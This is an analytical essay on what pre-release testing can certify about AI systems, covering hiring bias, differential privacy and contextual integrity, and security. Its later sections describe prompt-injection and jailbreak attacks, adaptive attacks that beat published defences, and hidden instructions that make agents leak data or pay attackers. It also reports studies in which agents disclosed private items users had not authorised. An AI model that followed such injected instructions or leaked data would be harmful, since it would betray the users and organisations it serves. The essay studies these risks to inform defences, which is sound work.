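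All this evidence comes from one vendor, whose games may not resemble tools that read CVs. The researchers did not know which applicants would have done the jobs well or what recruiters did with the recommendations, so they could not count wrongful rejections or lost jobs. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have met the employers' needs. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

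### Base rates and error rates

A vendor might hope to avoid these difficulties by making the tool equally accurate for every group. But accuracy has several measures, and a tool usually cannot equalise all of them at once. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by an equation with four terms:

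- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk score who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool scores as low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool scores as high-risk.

In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by *N*(1 − *p*), the number of people who do not reoffend, gives

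FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 2,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.2, so 400 people reoffend. The tool flags 280 of them, along with 70 of the 1,600 who do not reoffend, for a false positive rate of 4.4 percent. In the second group the base rate is 0.5. The tool flags 700 of the 1,000 who reoffend and 175 of the 1,000 who do not, for a false positive rate of 17.5 percent. The tool treats the groups equally by Northpointe's standard but not by ProPublica's, because it flags people who do not reoffend four times as often in the second group.

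In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, the base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which widened the gap in false positive rates.

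The equation implies that a tool with equal PPV and equal error rates across groups in one population cannot keep all of them equal in another where the groups' base rates differ, unless it makes no false flags or catches no one. It doesn't predict which of these quantities will change. In the earlier example of two benefit agencies, the classifier had the same error rates at both, but the share of its flags that were correct fell sharply where fraud was rare. A certificate of fairness therefore has to state which measure the assessor used and in what population.

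The harm from a false positive also depends on how the court uses the score. Chouldechova considers a policy under which defendants with high-risk scores get a longer sentence. If the longer sentence is 12 months and the shorter one is 2, then at the false positive rates above, people in the second group who would not have reoffended serve 1.3 months more on average than their counterparts in the first. If the court instead used the scores to decide who should be offered help to avoid reoffending, a false positive would mean offering help to someone who did not need it.

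### Predicting the wrong thing

A tool can predict its target equally well for every group and still disadvantage one of them if the target is badly chosen. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, and its predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for white ones. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as sick, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

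The developer could have exposed the problem before any hospital used the program by testing it against a measure of health in stored records. A test against costs would have missed the problem, however many patients it covered. The researchers and the manufacturer also developed the remedy in the laboratory, where a version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

The scoring tool could go wrong in a similar way. If its vendor trained it to find people who stay for a year, and women at past employers left sooner because their managers treated them badly, the tool might accurately predict that women would leave and score them lower. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a related problem in the test data. Sariola and colleagues, using records from a study of age discrimination, found that classifiers could look unbiased by the usual measures and still have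 a 10-point disparity once the researchers corrected biased labels. In some conditions, the measured discrimination changed direction.

The same paper objects that fairness tests often assume that a tool is competent. A tool that scored applications at random would have an impact ratio close to 1.0 in any large test, but employers who relied on it would turn away good applicants from every group.

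### Fair parts in an unfair whole

Hiring usually has several stages. Applicants see an advertisement, a tool scores them, a recruiter reads some of the applications, and a manager interviews a few people. Suppose the tool's impact ratio is 0.85 and the manager's ratio among the people interviewed is also 0.85. Both stages satisfy the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

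Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved a more general result about individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. If *D*(*u*, *v*) measures how much two people, *u* and *v*, differ for that purpose on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances may differ by at most *D*(*u*, *v*). For example, two equally qualified people, for whom *D* is zero, must have the same chance of seeing a job advertisement.

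Now suppose a website can show only one advertisement, and a seller of household goods outbids the employer whenever both bid. The employer bids for each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.8. The seller bids for the first with probability 0.5 and for the second with probability 0.1, which is fair for its own purpose if the first is more likely to buy. The first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, although neither advertiser has broken its own fairness rule. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks where people differ in relevant ways, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair when they compete, whichever rule decides between them.

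The theorem proves that such failures can happen but not that they are common, though Dwork and Ilvento cite field studies of online advertising that found the same pattern. They also show that fair combinations exist. If the website chooses an advertiser at random, without looking at the person, and then lets that advertiser decide whether to bid, the result is fair for both tasks. This requires someone to control the whole website, but in hiring, different organisations usually run the advertisement, the screening tool and the interview.

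Dwork and Ilvento point out that carefully combined components can make a fair system even when some of them look unfair alone, so testing one component is not enough to show whether the whole is fair. For instance, an employer might review by hand every application that a screening tool rejects and restore the people it wrongly marked down.

### Language models in hiring

Many employers now use large language models to read applications, and researchers can test these models with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each, using names that Americans tend to associate with Black or white people, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screening. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 models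 from 2024 or later significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine of them significantly favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. The oldest model was also the only one that favoured men, and most of the others favoured women.

The effect of these small percentage-point gaps on the impact ratio depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of 2.12 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.98 if the employer selects 90 percent of the favoured group, and 0.79 if it selects 10 percent.

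A model's result can also change when the test is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple tests in which instructions not to discriminate almost eliminated bias. They kept the instructions and added a company's name, its location and text from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Differences in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

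Small changes interacted in ways the researchers could not predict. With text from Meta's careers page, three leading commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and came back when the researchers also told them to be highly selective. None of the explanations mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter reading them would not have noticed anything wrong. Removing the names might not help, because the models also favoured candidates whose CVs mentioned a historically Black college.

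*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the systems it tested for finding suitable applicants were about as sensitive to changes unrelated to race or gender as to changes related to them. Apparent prejudice in fairness tests may therefore be partly general instability. Applicants can still lose places because of that instability, but the developer would need a different fix than for prejudice.

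Tests with paired CVs also can't find a rule that hurts one group through something other than the name. The two CVs differ only in the name, so the test finds bias that the name triggers, which is close to disparate treatment. If the scoring tool marks down everyone with a two-year gap in employment, a man and a woman with the same gap get the same score, but the rule will reject more women if more women have taken time out to raise children. *PopResume* (2026) tries to detect both kinds of bias by using CVs that represent the population and separating the ways race or gender can affect a score. It reports five patterns of discrimination that overall fairness measures miss. It also acknowledges that nobody can directly observe how unfair a model really is in hiring, so there is no true value to check the method against.

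### Finding discrimination before anyone applies

Karvonen and Marks ran their realistic tests in a laboratory too. Their results count against simple tests, but also show that a tester can find bias before an applicant encounters it by imitating an employer's instructions and adding details about the company. To reduce the bias, they located the internal activity associated with race and gender in four open models and moved it to a neutral midpoint. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by at most 3.7 points. They acknowledge that their tests still lacked detailed job descriptions and covered only Black and white, male and female candidates.

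*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) argues that detecting discrimination in recruitment requires testing, before deployment, how models respond to the wording of job advertisements. Testing before deployment is useful because a real applicant sends in one CV under one name, so an employer's records never show how a recruitment tool would have treated the same CV under another name. In a laboratory, the vendor can test both names in seconds and attribute any difference to the name. The vendor can also repeat the test whenever it replaces the model inside the tool, which is important because bias has changed direction from one generation of models to the next.

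Testing before release can benefit applicants considerably. Suppose a new version of the scoring tool passes applicants with one kind of name 3 percentage points less often than equally qualified applicants with other names, and half of the warehouse company's 8,000 qualified applicants a year have that kind of name. If the vendor finds and removes the gap before release, about 120 more applicants with those names will get past the cut-off each year.

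## Whether privacy guarantees can certify against privacy harm

Differential privacy limits what a data release or a trained model can reveal about any one person's record. That limit stays the same when someone new starts using the release or model, whereas a screening tool's impact ratio can change with each new employer. Differential privacy is therefore the strongest case for certifying against a deployment-dependent harm in advance, though it covers only part of what people mean by privacy.

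### The definition

A survey method for asking about illegal behaviour illustrates the idea. Each participant tosses a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has broken the law answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not does so with probability 1/4, so a "yes" does not incriminate anyone. The researchers can still estimate how many participants have broken the law. If 350 of 1,000 people answer "yes", about 20 percent have done so (twice 0.35, minus 0.5).

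The computer scientists Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the general definition. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *x* and *y* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Here exp(ε) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. If δ is zero, adding or removing one record cannot make any output more than exp(ε) times as likely as before. In the survey this ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accurate results.

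δ is roughly the probability that the limit fails. It has to be tiny, because even with ε at zero and δ at one in a million, the definition allows publishing the full record of one person chosen at random from a million.

The loss of accuracy can be small for large groups. Dwork and Roth calculate that if a statistician used ε = 1 and δ = 0 to publish how many people in the 2010 US census had each of 10,000 first names, there would be a 95 percent chance that no count was off by more than about 12. To train a model with differential privacy, a developer typically limits how much each example can change the model at each step and adds random noise to the change.

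### Attackers with outside knowledge

Older methods of protecting data fail when an attacker knows something the publisher did not plan for. In 1997, Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in anonymized medical records by matching sex, postcode and date of birth to a public list of voters. Publishing only totals does not solve the problem. An attacker who learns how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it, can work out whether X has it.

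Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows, because outside knowledge affects only what the attacker believes before seeing the output. Suppose the attacker knows every record in a database except one person's, and wants to know whether that record is there. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the output are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the output's probabilities with and without the record. When δ is zero, that ratio is at most exp(ε), whatever the other records contain. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore end up assigning a probability of at most exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)) to the record being there.

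| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits on what an attacker can learn, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at ε = 8 the proof rules out very little, so a "differentially private" label is of little use without the value of ε. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for NIST, reports a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20. Near and Darais add that the higher values in that range may give meaningful protection in some situations, but not always.

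### Repeated releases and the unit of protection

When an organisation publishes several results from the same data, their ε values add up, as do their δ values. If the vendor of the job-application scoring tool trains a new version on the same applicants every month with ε = 1, the total after eight months is at most 8, and the limit on how confident an attacker who starts at even odds can become has risen from 73 to 99.97 percent. Some methods give a tighter total for long series of releases, but it still grows. A certificate for the first version would remain true of that version while the applicants' overall protection got weaker.

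Dwork and Roth prove that further processing of a private output cannot weaken its privacy guarantee without more access to the original data. An attacker can therefore query the released model a million times, or combine its answers with any other database, without changing the guaranteed limit on privacy loss.

The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as one record. OpenDP's *The Local Model* gives the example of a data set of taxi trips. A guarantee for each person hides whether someone took any trips, while a guarantee for each trip may reveal roughly how many trips that person took. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes *k*ε for a group of *k* records. If the vendor protects each application with ε = 0.5 and someone has applied 12 times, the total ε for that person is 6. An observer who starts at even odds could then become at most 99.8 percent certain, instead of at most 62 percent.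 The same rule applies to a family of four who always join a study together, because learning that one of them took part reveals that all of them did.

The unit of protection can also include a period of time. According to a list on the blog *Ted is writing things*, Apple learns new words for its keyboard suggestions with ε = 16 for each user on each day. By simple addition, that is 112 over a week. Dwork and Roth describe a man who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops, which might lead an analyst to conclude that he has diabetes. A guarantee for each purchase would hide whether he bought bread on a particular Tuesday, but might not hide the change in his habits.

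### Attacks as tests of leakage

Most developers do not train with differential privacy, so they have no ε to report. They can instead attack their own model to see what training data it leaks. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the data. One early version targeted genetic studies that had published only averages. Someone who had a person's DNA could compare it with the averages for patients and for the general population to judge whether that person was among the patients and therefore had the disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then closed public access to such averages.

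Machine-learning models can leak in a similar way because they are often more confident about examples from their training data. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists a 2017 paper by Shokri and colleagues on membership attacks against commercial machine-learning services. It also lists a 2014 paper by Fredrikson and colleagues on attribute inference, in which an attacker deduces an unknown fact about a person from known ones.

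The definition of differential privacy shows what such an attack can prove. Let *S* be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to answer "this person was in the data". Then

true positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false positive rate + δ.

Suppose an attack flags 20 percent of the people in the training data as members and wrongly flags 1 percent of comparable people outside it. Leaving aside δ and sampling error, ε must be at least the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If the vendor had claimed ε = 1, the attack would have refuted the claim, because at that ε an attack with a 1 percent false positive rate can flag at most 2.7 percent of members.

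If the attack fails and flags 1 percent of both groups, the calculation shows only that ε is at least zero, which is true of every system. Another attacker might use a better method or know more about the people in the data, so a failed attack puts no upper bound on leakage. It can still improve a forecast, particularly if the testers were skilled and tried many methods.

Average results can also hide serious leaks. If an attacker identifies 10 records out of 10,000 with certainty and guesses the rest by coin toss, the expected accuracy is 50.05 percent, so the attack appears to have failed. Those 10 people may have the most unusual records, and Dwork and Roth note that such people may need privacy most.

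Attacks are worth running even when a developer has a proof, because the proof is about an algorithm and the program may not match it. For example, when a computer rounds decimals, some outputs can become possible only if a particular person's record is in the data, which breaks the guarantee.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Dwork and Roth's best-known example is a study finding that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes then raises his premiums. The study has affected him, but it would have reached the same conclusion whether or not he took part. Dwork and Roth conclude that the study did not leak his information. The finding itself harmed him, though it might also help him if it persuades him to stop smoking.

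The insurer now knows more about the man's health than he chose to reveal, which is arguably what people fear when they ask for privacy. But a rule against learning anything about anyone would forbid nearly all research. If an analyst wrongly believes that everyone has two left feet, any accurate survey will change what the analyst believes about every individual. Dwork and Roth are probably right that no useful release of data could meet such a rule. The man still pays the higher premium, though, and he could not have learned of that risk from a certificate of differential privacy.

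The problem applies to AI because models make inferences about people who were not in their training data. If the scoring tool learned that certain gaps in a CV often go with chronic illness, it could mark down a new applicant who has those gaps. A privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1 for the past applicants in the training data would not prevent this.

Differential privacy also does not address how a developer obtained the data. A company could copy medical records without permission and then train on them with a very low ε. It also does not restrict who receives information that never passes through the private procedure. If the bank's recruiter forwards an applicant's file to the applicant's current employer, the tool's training guarantee does not cover that disclosure.

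### Contextual integrity

These omissions are central to a different account of privacy, Nissenbaum's (2004) *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, which argued that information should be gathered and shared according to the norms of the setting. Since the aim is not secrecy, a patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about a symptom, but the doctor would violate that privacy by telling the patient's employer. NIST similarly describes privacy in terms of norms and practices that help safeguard autonomy, identity and dignity.

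Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which it passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a court's warrant

Changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, people in a street can see one another, but someone filmed by a security camera cannot see who is watching, so the flow is no longer reciprocal even though the information may be the same.

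Breaching an existing norm counts against a new practice but does not rule it out, since the norm itself may be bad. Nissenbaum would then compare how the two affect the interests of the people involved, wider values such as freedom and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine because patients who fear exposure may lie to doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. The same reasoning can count against a patient's wishes, for example when public health officials need to trace an infection.

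### The census as a hard case

The US census is a good test of both accounts because residents have to answer it. The law requires the Census Bureau to publish counts detailed enough for drawing electoral districts, but forbids it to publish anything that would identify a person. The Bureau used to exchange some details between records before publishing, a method called swapping. Its own researchers found that an outsider could still re-identify most Americans from the published figures, and the Bureau switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census.

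Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, point out that Nissenbaum's five parameters cannot distinguish the two methods, because the sender, recipients, subjects, types of information and legal conditions are the same under both. They therefore add a sixth parameter for technical properties, including ε. But the definition of differential privacy does not determine the right value of ε, which depends on what the census is for and how much risk the law allows. At ε = 0 the counts would be useless for drawing districts, and with no limit on ε they could identify people, so the right value lies somewhere in between.

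Nissenbaum imagines the Bureau giving its raw data to the immigration service. In a harder variation, immigration officials get no special access to the data and use the published counts by ethnicity to choose which streets to search.

| | Differential privacy | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The Bureau publishes noisy counts for drawing districts | Limits what the counts reveal about each resident | Appropriate if the counts are accurate enough and identify nobody |
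| The Bureau gives raw answers to immigration officials | Sets no limit, because the answers contain no noise | Breaks an existing norm, so the Bureau would need a strong justification |
| Officials use the published counts to choose streets to search | No violation, because one resident hardly changes a count | No change in the five parameters, although the use is new |

Neither account gives a quick answer for the last row. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded that the theory may need a further parameter for use, as the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged. Without one, the best objection the theory can make is probably about purpose. If residents expect such searches, some will avoid the census, much as frightened patients avoid doctors, and the counts will be less accurate. No test of the Bureau's software could confirm that prediction about how people will behave.

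### Agents that disclose too much

Researchers now use contextual integrity to test language models, which increasingly handle people's messages and files. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39 percent of the time, and later research that substantially reduced such disclosure in a model through further training.

Agents that work across several applications have more chances to disclose information they should withhold. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list and other applications. Each of the 117 scenarios had a recipient, items the agent had to share and items it had to leave out. On average, the agents disclosed at least one forbidden item in 67.9 percent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 13.7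 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the best at including the required items.

Refusals can make an agent look more careful than it is. GPT-5.4 disclosed forbidden items in 18.8 percent of all scenarios, but it declined to act in 41.9 percent. Among the scenarios it attempted, the disclosure rate was 32.4 percent (18.8 / 58.1).

Goel and Gurevych also had two agents operate the applications themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed forbidden items in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other result, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 8 of 10. These rates were higher than in the simpler test, but there were too few runs to estimate them precisely. In one run, a user asked Opus to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list. Opus sent all 12, including personal ones about a vet and a plumber.

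Goel and Gurevych built the scenarios with a search that favoured those in which other agents completed the task and leaked something, so the 67.9 percent is not a forecast for ordinary offices, and they treat the results as a comparison between agents. They also used their own judgement of what is appropriate to share when deciding which items to forbid. They acknowledge that such norms vary between cultures, organisations and users, so Nora's team might consider it appropriate to share everything.

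The test still led to a useful fix. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing. Disclosure in attempted tasks fell from 51.7 to 16.2 percent on average, and the share of tasks with all the required items rose from 63.2 to 86.3 percent. A separate filter that was not given the task also reduced leaks, but it removed so much required information that only 22.5 percent of tasks had all the required items.

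*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) studied disclosure over a whole conversation in which one language model held private information and another tried to obtain it. The models shared information with recipients who needed it and were entitled to it, but also with some who were not entitled to it. Differential privacy in training would not have prevented this or the message to Nora, because in both cases the information was in the model's input.

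### What a privacy certificate can cover

Near and Darais want a standard that would let assessors certify differential privacy, because most buyers cannot judge the mathematics. When NIST published the final guidelines in March 2025, it offered them as help in thinking about claims such as a vendor's guarantee that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. NIST's *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) proposed a public database of deployments that would let buyers compare vendors' choices.

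For the scoring tool, an assessor could certify that the training procedure satisfies stated values of ε and δ for each applicant's entire history, counting every version released so far. This would guarantee against one harm, the additional risk that past applicants face because their records helped to train the tool, and it would hold at the hospital, the warehouse company and the bank. The assessor would also have to check the program and the vendor's security, which can get worse after the assessor leaves. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee.

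An auditor can check for wrongful collection before release too, but has to look at contracts and consent records. A membership test might show that the vendor used someone's application, but not whether the vendor had permission.

No similar guarantee is available against inferences from population patterns. The vendor can test how accurately the tool's outputs reveal illness or pregnancy in stored applications, and can remove inputs that make these inferences easier. But the test result is a forecast of what employers could infer, and an employer that combines the scores with its own staff records may be able to infer more.

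Disclosure to the wrong person falls between these cases. A developer can sometimes turn a norm into a rule that software enforces. *PIMENTO* (2026), for example, turns written norms about who may see what into restricted views of a database, and combines them with differential privacy. An assessor could certify that the software enforces the rule, but the organisation would still have to decide whether the rule is right. When an agent has to use judgement, tests can support only a forecast. Limiting the agent's access gives stronger protection. An agent that can open the shopping list but not the to-do list cannot send Nora the vet's appointment.

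## Whether security tests can certify against attack

An overload test of the job-application scoring tool should give much the same result for every customer, but NIST counts this kind of resilience as only one part of security. The other parts involve attackers, who often study the defence before choosing how to attack and may use a method that nobody had devised when testing ended.

The statistics used for accidental faults also don't apply to attacks. Suppose the tool mishandles one application in a million. A vendor that tries 3,000 applications at random will almost certainly see no failure, and can soundly forecast that failures will be rare among ordinary applicants. But an attacker who finds an application that the tool mishandles can submit it every day and succeed every time.

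A security result therefore means little without a threat model. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) define this in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* as the assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. They add that evidence of robustness to one kind of change doesn't establish robustness to every other kind.

### NIST's terms for attacks

NIST published a new draft of its attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), on 9 November. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Its keywords include four broad kinds of attack:

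- evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong
- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from
- privacy breach, in which an attacker extracts information that the system should protect
- abuse, in which an attacker turns a working system to a purpose of their own

According to NIST's notice of the draft (2026), this edition focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them. It also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the previous edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) used "AI". NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so the terms may still change.

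A buyer can use this scheme to ask what a test left out. If the vendor let testers submit altered CVs and see only the final score, the test provides evidence about evasion by an outsider, but none about attacks by a former employee who kept a copy of the model or by someone who planted false records in the training data.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Two kinds of attack on language models dominate recent research. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them as if they came from its user.

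Developers often test defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with a fixed list of attacks, many of which worked on older models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with adaptive attackers, who see how a defence responds and change their approach. For the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the promising ones to produce the next round. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

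Researchers tested 12 published defences and found that attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. Two of the defences only change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks the passages the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Human participants found 265 working attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

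These results refute any guarantee that the defences stop attackers, but they poorly predict how often a company would suffer a successful attack. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. They also tested each defence alone, whereas a company might use several. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller but still large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, with up to 50 percent of adaptive attacks getting past the defences that did best against fixed ones.

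Surviving an adaptive attack is better evidence of security than surviving a fixed list of attacks, provided the adaptive attack was serious. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to resist prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack that was too weak to provide this evidence. The researchers ran a program that improves its attacks by learning from partial successes, but against most defences it had none to learn from. They concluded that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

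*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more informative case of a defence surviving attack. An AI attacker made more than 20,000 attempts, over hundreds of rounds, to extract secrets from nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was an ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. A program can do this well when it is given the secrets to look for. Fraudulent payments would probably be harder to detect, because they may look just like genuine ones.

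Laboratory testers can be more effective than real attackers, because a developer can give them access to the model's internal workings and months to study them. If these testers can't break the model, a buyer has good reason to expect that attackers with less information and time will usually fail too.

No amount of such testing can guarantee that a model will resist every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that no finite set of guardrails can stop them all. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that no finite set of consistent rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. It doesn't provide a way to find the prompts that get through, and finding one may be very expensive. NIST, where Vassilev works, therefore recommends continual attack exercises and updates to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. It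 also recommends limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. For example, a model with no connection to a bank account can't send money even if its guardrails fail.

### What certified robustness proves

Certified robustness avoids the contest between attackers and defenders by proving that no attack within a stated limit can work. One widely used method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, labels them with a classifier and returns the most common label.

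Suppose the classifier labels at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies "stop sign", where *p* is more than half. If an attacker alters the original image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts slightly too, but it still overlaps heavily with the old cloud, so "stop sign" remains the most common label. The paper proves that this holds for every alteration smaller than

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

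where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. The program can only estimate *p* from a sample, so in practice the result holds with a high stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1 here. An attacker could change every one of them by almost 0.003 without changing the label. But turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee, and a sticker on the sign would be far outside it.

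The guarantee must also be calculated separately for each image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified against alterations smaller than 0.5 for 49 percent of test images. A deployed system can repeat the calculation for each new photograph, which few other laboratory results allow. The calculation establishes only that small changes would not alter the label, whether or not the label is correct.

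Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. They can put a sticker on a sign or photograph it from an odd angle. The problem is worse with text, because a small change can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and someone who injects instructions into an email can add whole paragraphs. A proof that an email assistant behaves the same when an attacker replaces any three words would not cover an attacker who replaces four.

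### Prompt injection and permissions

What an attacker gains from prompt injection depends on what the system can read and do. Suppose the hospital, the warehouse company and the bank all run the scoring tool on the same language model, with the same laboratory results. At the hospital, where the tool can access only applications, an applicant might raise their score by hiding a request for a high score in their CV. The warehouse company's tool can also send email, so hidden instructions could make it forward other applicants' details to a stranger. At the bank, where the tool can read staff records, hidden instructions might make it reveal those records in its output.

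A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant to handle invoices, and each year it receives 50 that contain hidden instructions. In laboratory tests with a fixed list of attacks, the model followed such instructions 2 percent of the time. One version of the assistant only summarises invoices for an employee, while the other can pay them.

| | Read-only assistant | Assistant that can pay |
|---|---|---|
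| Result of a successful injection | A misleading summary | A payment to the attacker |
| Average cost of each success | $200 of staff time | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly loss if 2% succeed | $200 | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly loss if attackers adapt and 50% succeed | $5,000 | $500,000 |

Letting the assistant pay invoices multiplies the loss by 100 at either success rate. This probably understates the difference, because attackers favor targets where they can steal more, and a company known to allow such payments should expect more than 50 attempts. Accidental faults don't usually become more likely when they would do more damage.

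"Read-only" also needs a strict definition. If the assistant can open web links while it reads, hidden instructions may get it to leak confidential text by putting it in a web address. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison warned against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft. A test of the model alone can't establish how many of the three a customer will combine. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners about a list of robustness audit requirements drawn from earlier research, and the practitioners' comments added a requirement on external components and suppliers.

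The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. NIST's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among measures organisations already use for agents. Ordinary software can enforce much of it, for example by refusing payments above $500 or to accounts that staff have not registered. An assessor could then certify a limit on each payment even if the model follows every hidden instruction it reads.

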